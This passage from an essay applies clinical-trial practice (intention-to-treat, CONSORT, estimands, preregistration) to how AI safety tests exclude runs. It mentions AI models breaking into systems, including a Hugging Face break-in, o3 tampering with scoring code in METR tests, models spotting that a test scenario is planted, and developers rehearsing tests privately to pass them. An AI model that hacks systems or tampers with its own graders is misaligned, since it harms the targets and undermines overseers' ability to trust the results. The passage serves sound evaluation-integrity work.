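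Sackett had used a similar rule more carefully in a stroke-prevention trial of aspirin and sulfinpyrazone (Sackett 2004, *Events*). Because sulfinpyrazone needed about a week to work, his team excluded events in the first week of treatment from every group, including patients who were not taking sulfinpyrazone. When the team reran the analysis with all the excluded events restored, sulfinpyrazone remained ineffective and aspirin looked even better. Sackett nevertheless advises against excluding events in this way, and prefers to enrol enough patients that the irrelevant events make little difference.

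### How much exclusions usually matter

People remember these two trials because the exclusions mattered so much, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. *Deviation from intention to treat analysis in randomised trials* (Abraha, Cherubini and colleagues, 2015) looked for a general pattern in 310 trials. It compared trials reported as counting every patient in their randomly assigned group with trials reported as departing from this, such as by counting only patients who took at least one dose.

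Trials that left some participants out of the analysis reported larger benefits than trials that counted everyone. Their odds ratios (the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it) were on average 0.83 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.96. If the trials that counted everyone found an odds ratio of 0.80, the others would typically find about 0.66.

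This compares different trials, and those that depart from the standard analysis may have other weaknesses. Abraha and colleagues adjusted for several of these, including size, funding and whether any patients were missing from the analysis, and the ratio barely changed, at 0.80. That makes the result more robust but harder to explain, because if the missing patients were responsible for the whole difference, adjusting for them should have reduced it.

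A more direct test is to restore the missing patients to the same trials. *Individual Participant Data (IPD) Meta-analyses of Randomised Controlled Trials* describes doing this for 133 cancer trials. The original analyses had excluded patients in 69% of the trials, with some leaving out as many as 38%, and often excluded more from the experimental treatment group. The researchers recovered data on about 1,800 of the excluded patients. Without them, the combined results would have favoured the experimental treatments, though usually only slightly. The largest change was for chemotherapy in soft tissue sarcoma, where the estimated reduction in the death rate shrank from 15% to 10% and the p-value rose from 0.06 to 0.16.

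Exclusions can also make a treatment look worse. *The effects of excluding patients from the analysis in randomised controlled trials* (Nüesch, Trelle and colleagues, 2009) examined 167 trials and concluded that exclusions often bias results, but that the size and direction of the bias are unpredictable. A later review, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, also found overestimated treatment effects in some studies of missing patients and underestimated effects in others.

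A reader therefore can't correct a published result by subtracting a standard percentage. The only dependable remedy is to see the excluded cases. AI testing probably has even less basis for a standard correction, because nobody seems to have collected a comparable set of results with and without the excluded runs.

### Counting everyone who started

Trial researchers now generally prefer an *intention-to-treat analysis*, which counts every participant in the group they were assigned to, whatever happened later. Schulz and Grimes summarise the principle as "once randomised, always analysed as assigned." For example, a patient assigned to surgery who refuses the operation still counts as part of the surgery group.

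Random assignment makes the groups in a trial alike, apart from chance, in everything that might affect the result, including things nobody has measured. Removing people after assignment can undo this, but removing them beforehand can't, because nobody belongs to a group yet. Early removal may still make the findings relevant to fewer patients. Similarly, an AI tester who discards an odd prompt before any model has seen it changes what the test measures, but cannot be favouring one model's results.

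A few exceptions are acceptable. According to *Post-randomisation exclusions*, researchers can leave out people whom they assigned too early and who never received treatment, if the assignment could not have influenced whether they received it. Schulz and Grimes would also let an outside reviewer remove ineligible patients, if the reviewer uses information collected at the time of assignment and doesn't know who got which treatment.

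The equivalent in an AI test would be to drop a run only for a fault the model could not have caused, and to judge this from records that do not show how the run ended. Many so-called infrastructure errors would not justify dropping a run. Two of the four intrusions by Claude models began when the model lost contact with its target, so a tester who dropped every run with an unreachable target would have dropped both.

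Trials that name a rule do not always follow it. *Intention-to-treat analysis* (2002) examined 100 trial reports that mentioned an intention-to-treat analysis and found that only 42 had included everyone. Schulz and Grimes describe a related "exclusion paradox", in which trials that mention no exclusions look cleaner than trials that list them but tend to be of lower quality, probably because many had exclusions and did not report them. A system card that covers thousands of long runs and reports no excluded runs deserves similar suspicion, since some of the runs will almost certainly have crashed.

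Medical journals address this with a reporting checklist called CONSORT, first published in 1996. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items and a flow diagram that tracks participants through enrolment, assignment, follow-up and analysis. Six parts of the checklist directly concern exclusions, and the last column of the table gives a possible equivalent for each in a system card.

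| CONSORT item | What a trial report should give | Equivalent for an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Important changes after the trial began, with reasons | Changes to the grader, prompts or rules after the first run |
| 21b | Who is included in each analysis, and in which group | Which runs count towards each failure rate |
| 21c | How the analysis handled missing data | How the tester scored runs that crashed or produced no readable answer |
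| 22a | Numbers assigned, treated as intended and analysed | Numbers of runs planned, completed as intended and scored |
| 22b | Losses and exclusions in each group, with reasons | Runs removed for each model, with reasons |
| 26 | Numbers analysed, results and their precision | Failures, runs counted and the margin of error |

Item 10 also covers outcome switching, in which researchers report different outcomes from the ones they planned without disclosing the change. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* explains a companion guideline for the plan that researchers write before a trial. Under that guideline, the plan should define which participants each analysis will include.

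The checklists seem to help. In a review of evaluations covering 16,604 trials, papers in journals that endorsed CONSORT reported 25 of 27 items more completely than papers in other journals. Hopewell and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove CONSORT caused the difference, since better journals may be more likely to endorse it. CONSORT also covers only reporting, so researchers can follow it and still make a bad exclusion, but readers then have the numbers they need to object.

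### Saying in advance what a later event will mean

Counting every patient can still give a misleading result. Suppose a patient in a painkiller trial gives up on the painkiller and takes morphine. The patient's pain score that evening will be excellent, and a simple intention-to-treat analysis would count it in the painkiller's favor.

The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and drug companies, addressed such cases in its 2019 guideline ICH E9(R1). The council asks researchers to define an *estimand*, a precise description of the quantity the trial is meant to estimate. The definition covers the treatments, patients, outcome, the statistic that summarises the outcome, and how the analysis will handle *intercurrent events*. These are events after treatment starts, like the dose of morphine, that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists.

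The guideline describes five ways to handle such an event. The table applies them to the painkiller trial and to an invented version of the office test in which the shared drive goes offline halfway through some runs.

| Strategy | Patient takes morphine | Shared drive goes offline |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the pain score anyway | Count whatever the model did, before and after the fault |
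| Hypothetical | Estimate the pain score without morphine | Estimate what the model would have done with a working drive |
| Composite | Count taking morphine as a failure of the painkiller | Count the outage as a failure, if the model caused it |
| While on treatment | Use only scores from before the morphine | Count only what the model did before the fault |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would not need morphine on either treatment | Compare two models only on tasks where the drive would stay up for both |

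Which of these strategies is right depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester who wants to know how a model behaves when its tools break should use the treatment policy strategy, which counts behaviour after the fault. A tester who wants to know how the model handles files on a normal day might choose the hypothetical strategy, but must then explain how to estimate what the model would have done without the fault. The last strategy is the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe which tasks would have gone smoothly for both models.

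The same approach helps with evaluation awareness. In the earlier example, a model failed 10% of all its runs, but 12.5% of those in which it voiced no suspicion. The first figure is a treatment policy estimate. The second could be a hypothetical estimate of how often an unsuspecting model would fail, but only if the suspicious runs would have failed at the same rate as the rest had the model not been suspicious. A tester who defines the estimand beforehand can't choose the lower figure after seeing the results.

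ICH E9(R1) also distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data. A patient who takes morphine still has a pain score, though its meaning is unclear, while a patient who moves abroad may have no score. AI testers often label both unrealistic runs and crashed runs "invalid", although an unrealistic run that finished has a result and a crashed run may not.

### What 50 excluded runs can hide

Suppose a system card reports that a model failed 2.0% of the time in a safety test, and mentions in a footnote that the figure leaves out infrastructure errors and unrealistic runs. The tester's own records show this flow:

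- The tester planned and started 500 runs.
- The tester removed 30 runs as infrastructure errors, leaving 470.
- A reviewer removed another 20 as unrealistic, leaving 450.
- The model failed nine of the 450 remaining runs, which gives 2.0%.

If the tester finds that the 50 excluded runs contain 11 failures, the full count is 20 failures in 500 runs, or 4.0%. This count includes the excluded failures in the numerator and all the excluded runs in the denominator. *Addressing Dichotomous Data for Participants Excluded from Trial Analysis* recommends the same method for excluded patients whose results are available.

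The excluded runs in this example failed 22% of the time, 11 times as often as the others. Such a gap can arise whenever the reason for exclusion is related to the model's behaviour. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* likewise warns that patients excluded after assignment are unlikely to be representative. The usual margin of error doesn't account for this problem. For nine failures in the 450 remaining runs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1% to 3.8%, which falls short of the failure rate across all runs.

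A breakdown by reason would show which exclusion had more effect on the failure rate. Suppose one of the 11 excluded failures was in the runs with infrastructure errors and the other ten were in the unrealistic runs. Restoring only the runs with infrastructure errors gives 10 failures in 480 runs, or 2.1%, while restoring only the unrealistic runs gives 19 in 470, or 4.0%. Debate should then focus on how the reviewer judged realism, since the infrastructure errors make little difference.

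If the outcomes of the excluded runs are unknown, the tester can still work out the limits. With *x* failures among the runs counted, *m* runs excluded and *N* runs in total,

lowest possible rate = *x*/*N*, and highest possible rate = (*x* + *m*)/*N*.

Here the rate lies between 9 of 500 (1.8%) and 59 of 500 (11.8%). The lower limit assumes the model would have passed all 50 excluded runs, and the upper limit assumes it would have failed them all. Neither is likely, but narrowing the range requires evidence about the excluded runs.

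Some of that evidence may be easy to get. The 20 unrealistic runs finished, so their transcripts exist. If they contain ten failures, the failure rate for all 500 runs is between 3.8% (19 failures, if none of the 30 crashed runs counts as a failure) and 9.8% (49 failures, if all of them do). The published 2.0% therefore cannot be the rate for the full set, even though the outcomes of the crashed runs are still unknown.

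Schulz and Grimes quote a rule of thumb that losing fewer than 5% of participants probably causes little bias and losing more than 20% is a serious threat. They add that this rule can mislead when the outcome is rare, and offer a second rule, that the percentage of participants lost should not exceed the percentage who have the outcome. The invented test falls between the first rule's limits but clearly fails the second, since it excludes 10% of runs to measure a failure rate of about 2%. To satisfy the second rule, the tester could exclude only about ten of the 500 runs. This is hard to achieve in long agent tests, which crash often, but the rule suits a test of rare failures.

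A system card could summarize the results fairly in two sentences: "The model failed 20 of 500 runs (4.0%). Without the 30 infrastructure errors and 20 unrealistic runs, it failed 9 of 450 (2.0%)." The full count comes first because it should be the main result unless the tester declared and justified another one beforehand. The exclusion rule should also have a date, since Schulz and Grimes note that readers of a trial report usually can't tell when the researchers wrote a rule.

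### Results that AI testers have counted both ways

OpenAI did something close to this in April 2025, when it announced GPT-4.1. It left out 23 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they would not run on its computers, and the model solved 54.6% of the rest. OpenAI disclosed how many tasks it had left out and why, and that the score would be 52.1% if they counted as zero.

OpenAI disclosed less when it announced GPT-5 that August. It reported a score of 74.9% and noted that this covered a fixed set of 477 tasks, but did not give the score with the other 23 counted as zero, which would have been about 71.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, released two days earlier, had scored 74.5% on all 500 tasks, so which model ranked higher depended on the missing 23. GPT-5 may well have been better, since it would have scored about 76% by solving all of them, but readers couldn't tell from the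 published figures.

Scoring a missing task as zero is cautious in an ability test because it makes the model look less capable. In a safety test, it makes the model look safer, because a crashed run in which nobody saw the model do anything wrong counts as a pass. The failure rate then drops to the lowest possible figure, 1.8% in the example above. The cautious choice in a safety test is to count missing runs as failures. Even when testers count every run, the system card should specify how they scored the incomplete ones.

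When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, the model sometimes cheated, for instance by tampering with the code that timed or scored its work. METR counted those runs as failures, but also reported what the results would have been if it had accepted them. It estimated o3's *time horizon*, the length of task (in skilled human time) that the model completes half the time, at roughly an hour and a half. Accepting the cheating runs would have added only about five minutes to that estimate, but it would have raised o3's score on a set of AI research tasks above that of human experts.

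The difference arose because o3 cheated much more often on the research tasks. METR later counted cheating in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on those tasks, compared with eight of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on its general software tasks. Saying that cheating was rare would have been accurate for all the runs together but badly wrong for the research tasks.

METR used a composite strategy, in ICH E9(R1) terms, because it counted cheating runs as failures. This seems right for a measure of ability, because a model that rewrites the scoring code has not done the task. Dropping those runs would have been worse, as it would have hidden both the lack of a real solution and the bad behaviour. It would help if more developers reported safety failures this way, giving the alternative result even when they are confident in their own choice.

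### Where AI tests differ from trials

Testers can repeat a crashed run in minutes, whereas doctors in a clinical trial cannot repeat a month of a patient's treatment. When the crash had nothing to do with the model, repeating the run is better than excluding it. Testers should set the rule for repeats beforehand, for example that every run with a certain server error gets one replacement, whether or not the model had already failed. Otherwise they could easily keep repeating failed runs until the model passed.

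Replacing a crashed run can still mislead if the model's behaviour contributed to the crash. Suppose the server tends to crash when a model starts scanning the network, and the 50 replacement runs happen to finish with only one failure. The tester would report 10 failures in 500 runs, or 2.0%, although the original 50 contained 11 failures. The originals therefore have to stay in the records and the report. A tester can also restart a run from just before the fault, as Anthropic did when it investigated the 2026 intrusions, to see whether the model usually heads towards the same problem.

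Exclusions can still distort a result even when runs are cheap enough to repeat thousands of times. Running the test 5,000 times instead of 500 greatly narrows the margin of error due to chance. But if the tester still excludes 10% of the runs without knowing their outcomes, the lowest and highest possible failure rates remain 10 percentage points apart.

A bigger difference is that many safety tests have no comparison group. Intention-to-treat analysis protects a comparison between two randomly assigned groups, and exclusions that affect both groups in the same way may largely cancel out, which is why the seven-day rule did so little damage in the Anturane trial. When a test measures a single model's failure rate, there is no second group to offset the effect of exclusions. If two models each have 20 failures in 500 runs, and the tester excludes 50 runs with 11 failures from each, the comparison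 still correctly shows no difference, but each model's measured failure rate falls from 4% to 2%.

Some AI tests could use random assignment, and the clinical trial rule would then apply almost unchanged. A developer testing a new safeguard could randomly assign half its runs to use it. If the safeguard times out in some of those runs and lets a harmful answer through, they should stay in the safeguard group. The safeguard will sometimes fail for customers too, and they need to know how well it works with those failures included.

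Trials also analyze harm differently from benefit. Abraha and colleagues quote one trial that measured benefit in all the women assigned to a group, but measured safety only in those who had taken at least one dose. Including people who never took a drug can hide its side effects, just as including runs that never started can hide a model's failures. AI evaluations could sensibly count every run in which the model took at least one action, even if the server later crashed. A serious failure in an excluded run, such as a break-in at a real company during a misconfigured run, should also be reported separately, regardless of its effect on the failure rate. Under the CONSORT guidelines, trials should likewise report all harms in each group.

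Finally, the prompts in a safety test are not a random sample of what people ask a model to do. Trial patients aren't a random sample of sick people either, but Schulz and Grimes argue that trial results usually carry over reasonably well, because other patients tend to differ from trial patients in degree rather than in kind. Testers often write prompts to provoke failures, so neither 2.0% nor 4.0% in the example estimates how often the model fails in ordinary use. The full rate is only a more accurate account of how the model did on the test.

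AI testers have a better reason to remove cases than trial researchers usually do, because a badly written prompt may describe a situation that would never occur, while even an ineligible patient is real. But testers can recognise such a prompt without seeing the model's answers. Two reviewers could read all 500 prompts before the first run and reject those that fail a written standard of realism. If the need for a review becomes clear only after the run, they can still judge the prompts without reading the answers.

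## Preregistering an evaluation

An exclusion rule is more convincing if readers can verify that the tester wrote it before seeing the results. *Preregistration* lets them do so. The tester files a dated plan where nobody can change it without being noticed, runs the test, and reports the results against the plan. Medical researchers have registered trials for more than 20 years, and several teams have checked how closely the researchers followed their plans.

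### Planned and published outcomes in medicine

*Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared published trial reports with the protocols that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. A protocol is the plan for a trial, and it names the *primary outcome*, the main measure by which the researchers will judge the treatment. In 51 of 82 trials (62%), the researchers had changed, dropped or added at least one primary outcome, according to *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports*.

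All of these trials had written plans, but the plans were kept in committee files, where few readers could compare them with the results. An AI developer that writes a careful test plan but keeps it internal creates much the same problem.

The Danish comparison does not show why the outcomes changed. Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome, such as the arrival of a better blood test. But *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* covers four studies of this question, and all four found that researchers were more likely to report an outcome fully if it was statistically significant, with odds 2.2 to 4.7 times as high. In a survey described in *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed*, authors who had left out results on whether a treatment worked most often cited lack of space, lack of clinical importance and lack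 of statistical significance. Leaving out results because they were not significant biases the literature, but authors gave that reason openly, so many of them probably saw nothing wrong with it.

By 2015, leading journals expected researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked whether this had stopped researchers from quietly switching outcomes. The team examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. CONSORT's organisers listed all five journals as endorsing its checklist. The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors disclosed the change.

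Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies. The authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying these were new. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
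| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter. Editors at *JAMA* replied that errors in a registry were more of an issue for the people who oversee it. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial. Both journals also cited lack of space, although their papers included undeclared new outcomes. The *Annals* editors made a better argument, that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones and that a plan is "not an altar at which to worship". But CONSORT already allows researchers to change an outcome if they disclose and explain the change.

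COMPare is good evidence that registration does not prevent outcome switching, though it lets a patient outsider detect it. The project had no unregistered trials for comparison, so it can't show whether switching would have been more common without registration. The team also didn't judge whether each switch made the treatment look better, but an earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite did look at this. Across 27 studies, the median share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome was 31%, and where researchers could assess the effect, switching favoured significant results about half the time. The 31% is well below the Danish 62%, but the samples and methods differ too much to conclude that practice improved. In one 2013 comparison of registered surgical trials, 49% still had discrepancies.

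### Fewer successes after registration

One study suggests that registration changes what researchers conclude. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

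None of the earlier researchers had registered before publishing, and all of the later ones had. This sharp contrast is still weak evidence of cause, because the study cannot separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. Null results are also common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 such trials, of which 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

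The dates raise a further doubt. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, opened in 2000, but according to Kaplan and Irvin's list, 18 of the 25 later trials had started before then, so those researchers can only have registered partway through. Registering late could still have kept them from switching outcomes at the end, but it could not have influenced the trial's design.

Kaplan and Irvin report one more piece of evidence, though they don't claim to have shown cause. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in almost half the trials, close to the 57% before 2000.

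An AI tester has similar freedom to choose which result to emphasize. A tester who records whether a model opened, copied, altered or mentioned a forbidden file can report any of four failure rates as the main result, unless a preregistered plan has already named one.

### Why cheap tests need a plan

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that preregistration is useful for AI experiments because they are cheap and fast. High costs discourage medical researchers from trying many versions of a trial, but an AI researcher can try hundreds in an afternoon and publish one. Some researchers think preregistration is pointless for AI, because anyone can repeat an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. However, sharing the code only lets others repeat the published version, and they will not learn about the versions that the researcher abandoned.

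To show how much this matters, she tested whether language models are prone to *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model, instructions, questions and treatment of extreme answers, among other things. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have published any of these results and cited several models that happened to agree as support.

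Anchoring is not a safety problem, and safety testers usually have less freedom than this because their framework or benchmark fixes part of the design. But the treatment of extreme answers is a kind of exclusion rule, and Vaccaro's preregistration template covers several choices that safety testers also make. Researchers who use it specify the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the rules for refused or malformed answers, and the version and instructions of any grader model. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

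### PREP-Eval's six phases

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) offers a fuller procedure. It adapts a standard method for data-mining projects, adding one registration step before the test and another after it. The last column of the table applies each phase to the invented office test.

| Phase | What evaluators do | Office test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | State the purpose, what they will measure, and their resources and constraints | Find out whether customers can safely give the model access to their files |
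| 2. Evaluation design | Compare methods, choose one, give reasons, and specify the analysis | Choose 500 attack prompts and define the failure rate |
| 3. Project plan | Write the plan, gather comments, and lodge it in a time-stamped repository | Register the plan |
| 4. Data collection | Set up the test, run a pilot if needed, collect the full data and clean it | Try a few prompts, then run all 500 |
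| 5. Data analysis | Explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and check its assumptions | Calculate the failure rate and its margin of error |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draw conclusions, decide what to do next, and file a final report | Publish the result beside the plan |

Evaluators can go back a phase when something goes wrong and can depart from the plan at any point, but the final report must document and explain every departure. They can make the registration public or show it only to trusted outsiders.

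This is a sensible rule, but PREP-Eval still leaves room for after-the-fact reclassification. Its phase 5 tasks include defining and applying criteria for including or excluding data "if required", after evaluators have collected all the data and begun to explore it. A team could follow the procedure and still decide which runs to drop after reading the failures, as long as it documented what it did. Documenting a late exclusion is much better than hiding it, but evaluators should define these criteria in phase 2 and treat any exclusion decided later as a departure from the plan.

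Carro and colleagues demonstrate PREP-Eval on six cases, one of them an attempt to make GPT-3 produce false statements. Five are existing studies they rewrote in the new format, and the sixth is hypothetical. The cases show that the format fits many kinds of test, including red teaming, but they can't show whether registering a plan would have changed any results.

UK AISI, which evaluates the most advanced models, said in 2024 that it uses preregistration to speed up its work while maintaining quality, according to Carro and colleagues. They add that such proposals and statements give few details about how to preregister. An institute's internal plans can help keep its own staff disciplined, but the Danish trials had plans too. Readers benefit only if they, or someone they trust, can compare the plan with the published result.

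### What two reporting standards ask about plans

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts before writing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A reviewer scores a system card on 28 criteria, two of which concern timing. The first covers which scores would indicate that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the developer chose those scores before or after the test. The second covers what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer had registered this publicly or with a credible third party.

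Read literally, both criteria give full marks to a developer that admits it chose its threshold afterwards. This is deliberate, since McCaslin and colleagues grade how well developers report their tests and leave readers to judge the tests themselves. The questions are still useful because developers have to state when they set the threshold. Readers then don't have to guess, and if a company gives a false date, someone can later hold it to account for that specific falsehood.

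*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a project that collects published results into one searchable format. Its framework, drawn from a review of 52 papers on evaluation practice, includes preregistration. But the card itself omits commitments made before a run, because evaluators seldom publish them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues expect separate registration systems to hold these commitments. Evaluators can leave any field on the card blank.

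Their caution is understandable, given how little evaluators publish now. When Reuel and colleagues applied the format to about 100,000 published results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have no second figure for comparison. A compulsory field for the test plan would probably stay empty on nearly every card. But an optional link to a registration would add no burden, and readers could see when an evaluator had left it blank.

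### A registry with restricted access

Plans that contain attack prompts may be too sensitive to publish. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that national AI safety institutes, such as those in Britain and the United States, hold such plans in a secure registry. Approved auditors could read the plans, and independent reviewers would examine the methods before the evaluators collected any data. The proposal concerns *uplift studies*, which measure how much a model helps people do something harmful, but red teaming raises the same problem and could use the same registry.

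The institutes have the security clearances and expertise for this, but they have a conflict of interest because they also test models and would sometimes be registering plans with their own colleagues. American developers may also hesitate to tell the Commerce Department's testing body where they expect a model to fail, given that the department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. A registry that holds only plans, and receives results when the developer publishes them, would reduce that worry but not remove it.

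Whoever runs the registry should publish a short entry for each plan, giving its date, the developer and the general subject. Vaccaro and colleagues do not specify such entries, but without them the public could not tell whether a plan existed.

### A model registration

A registration for a single red-team test can fit on one page. The one below is for a version of the office test in which testers try to talk the model into opening payroll files.

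| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | March 9, before any test of this model version |
| Model | Version of March 6, with the settings and safeguards planned for release |
| Threat model | An employee who can send the model requests but may not see payroll files |
| Runs | 500 new attack prompts, one run each |
| Failure | The access log shows that the model opened a file outside its folder, whatever reason it gave |
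| Grader | A script reads all 500 logs. Two people then check every failure and 100 random passes, mixed together, without seeing the script's verdicts. The report gives their findings, but the script's count decides. |
| Exclusions | Only runs in which the server failed before the model's first action. Each gets one replacement, and if that also crashes, it counts as a failure. |
| Threshold | 15 failures |
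| Decision | With 15 or fewer, the company may release the model. With more, it must fix the model and register a new test with new prompts. |
| Earlier testing | 80 pilot runs on a February version, with seven failures. The testers reworded the failure rule once as a result. |
| Departures | The final report gives the date and reason for each, and the result under the original plan. |

With 15 failures in 500 runs, the failure rate is 3.0% and its 95% confidence interval extends to about 4.9%. The threshold therefore means the company wants to be fairly sure that the model fails on fewer than 5% of prompts like these.

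Suppose the script finds 18 failures, and in four of them the model wrote that the payroll folder looked planted. Without a registration, a reviewer could call those four runs unrealistic and drop them, leaving 14 failures, few enough to release the model. The registered exclusion rule doesn't allow this, so the release has to wait. The company can still discuss the four runs in its system card and argue that they matter less.

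A real mistake in the plan is harder to handle. Suppose the testers discover that the log records a file as opened when the model has only seen its name in a preview, and that this explains five of the 18 failures. They should check all 500 logs for errors in both directions, and report 18 failures under the original plan and 13 after the correction. The corrected figure is probably more accurate, but it also lets the company release its model. The cleanest solution is to register the corrected rule and run 500 new prompts, which might take a day. AI tests are easy to repeat, so testers seldom need to base a release decision on a late correction.

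### Can anyone preregister red teaming?

Red teamers often don't know what they are looking for. Nobody would have thought to register a failure rule for anything like the Hugging Face break-in. A plan that limited testers to expected failures would make red teaming worse.

The usual reply is to separate exploration from confirmation. Suppose a red teamer discovers by chance that the office model opens payroll files when the request mentions a tax audit. That discovery needs no plan, because one success proves the safeguard can fail. If the team wants to know how often the trick works, it can write 200 new requests that mention an audit, register a rule for what counts as a failure, and then run the requests. Vaccaro recommends the same division for behavioural experiments and would let researchers register a staged plan that states how early results will shape later tests.

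Registration can still improve open-ended red teaming when testers find nothing. A claim that experts searched for 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak depends on what the developer counts as universal and on whether the experts had planned to stop at 1,000 hours. The developer can register the definition and the stopping point before testing begins without restricting what the experts try.

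Developers could use the label "exploratory" as another way to set failures aside. For example, a developer could call an alarming break-in an exploratory finding and headline the registered test that the model passed. The label should limit only what people conclude about failure rates. It is no reason to omit a failure from the report or treat it as less serious, so a system card should list serious exploratory failures next to the registered results. If system cards do this, the objection is not a reason to avoid registering tests that produce a published failure rate, though it is still a good reason not to require a plan for every hour of red teaming.

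### Leaks, rehearsals and deadlines

A published plan may end up in a model's training data, or the developer's staff may use it to train the model to pass the evaluation. Testers can avoid the first problem by publishing only a short string of characters, which they calculate from the plan's file using a *hash function*. Nobody can work out the plan from the string, but if the testers later change even one word of the plan, the file will no longer produce the same string.

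A sealed plan proves when someone wrote it, but not that they wrote no others. A developer could seal five plans with five different thresholds and later reveal only the one its model met. The registry therefore has to number each developer's plans and show how many are still sealed. If the developer wrote the test, sealing the plan also doesn't hide the test from the developer's own training staff. An outside tester can largely solve that problem by keeping the prompts private until after the run.

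Private rehearsal is a harder problem. Suppose a model fails on 4% of the attack prompts that testers might write. It has about a 15% chance of passing the office test, which allows at most 15 failures in 500 runs. If the developer privately tries five independent sets of prompts, the model has about a 56% chance of passing at least one. The developer could then register that set, run it again and truthfully report that the model met a threshold fixed in advance.

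Vaccaro's template deals with this by asking researchers to disclose their pilot tests and confirm that they have not begun collecting data. She accepts that researchers can lie, but argues that a written statement makes lying riskier. Carro and colleagues add a safeguard by letting reviewers request changes to the plan. If a reviewer asks for 50 different prompts or a stricter failure rule, the developer's private results no longer match the registered test, so the developer has to run the test again.

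Both measures help, but neither lets outsiders verify what a developer did on its own computers. Outsiders can be confident only if an outside tester writes the prompts, registers the plan, and then receives the model. The developer may already have run its own trials, but not with those prompts. The objection still applies to tests that a developer designs and runs itself, and readers should treat the registration of such tests as a promise rather than proof.

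The most practical objection to preregistration is that release schedules may not leave time for it. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that PREP-Eval is a poor fit for evaluations on very short timelines, and developers often finish their tests in the last weeks before a launch. But most of a registration can be reused from one model to the next. A company that runs the office test on every release could register the failure rule, exclusions and threshold once, then take a few minutes to add each new version and date. Carro and colleagues also consider their full procedure unnecessary for routine tests whose methods and criteria are already settled. That is reasonable for the planning work, but a standing registration takes the least work for routine tests, and an unannounced change to the rules between two models would be most misleading in those tests.

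When someone invents a new test ten days before launch, the testers have little time to preregister it. They can register only a single paragraph with the failure rule, the exclusions and the number of runs. If they don't have time even for that, they can still publish the result and say that they had no plan.

A registration also achieves little if nobody checks the results against it. The trials in COMPare had registry entries or protocols, expert reviewers, and journals that officially supported the rules, yet 87% of the trials still had discrepancies. Developers publish system cards themselves, so there is no editor to whom an outsider could send a correction. A registry could give each plan a due date and automatically flag plans whose results never appeared. Somebody would still have to compare each plan with the system card by hand, and be able to publish what they find without the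 developer's permission.

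## Who decides how a failure is classified

A script can check whether a model opened a forbidden file, but even with a registered rule, a person usually has to decide whether a failure was misuse, an artefact of an unrealistic test, or "non-egregious". Doctors make similar judgements about side effects in clinical trials, and some of those judgements have hidden serious harm.

### Suicidal events under a milder name

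In Study 329, the drug company SmithKline Beecham tested the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, on young people with depression. The 2001 article on the results presented the drug as safe and effective. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft from a summary of the study report, with limited input from the named authors. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the company, by then part of GlaxoSmithKline, for consumer fraud.

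Researchers who reanalysed the trial in 2015 checked the original case report forms, in which doctors record what happens to each patient. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that they found adverse events in the wrong category, including some labelled "mood lability" (unstable moods) that they thought should have been labelled "suicidality". They concluded that the trial had shown neither safety nor efficacy.

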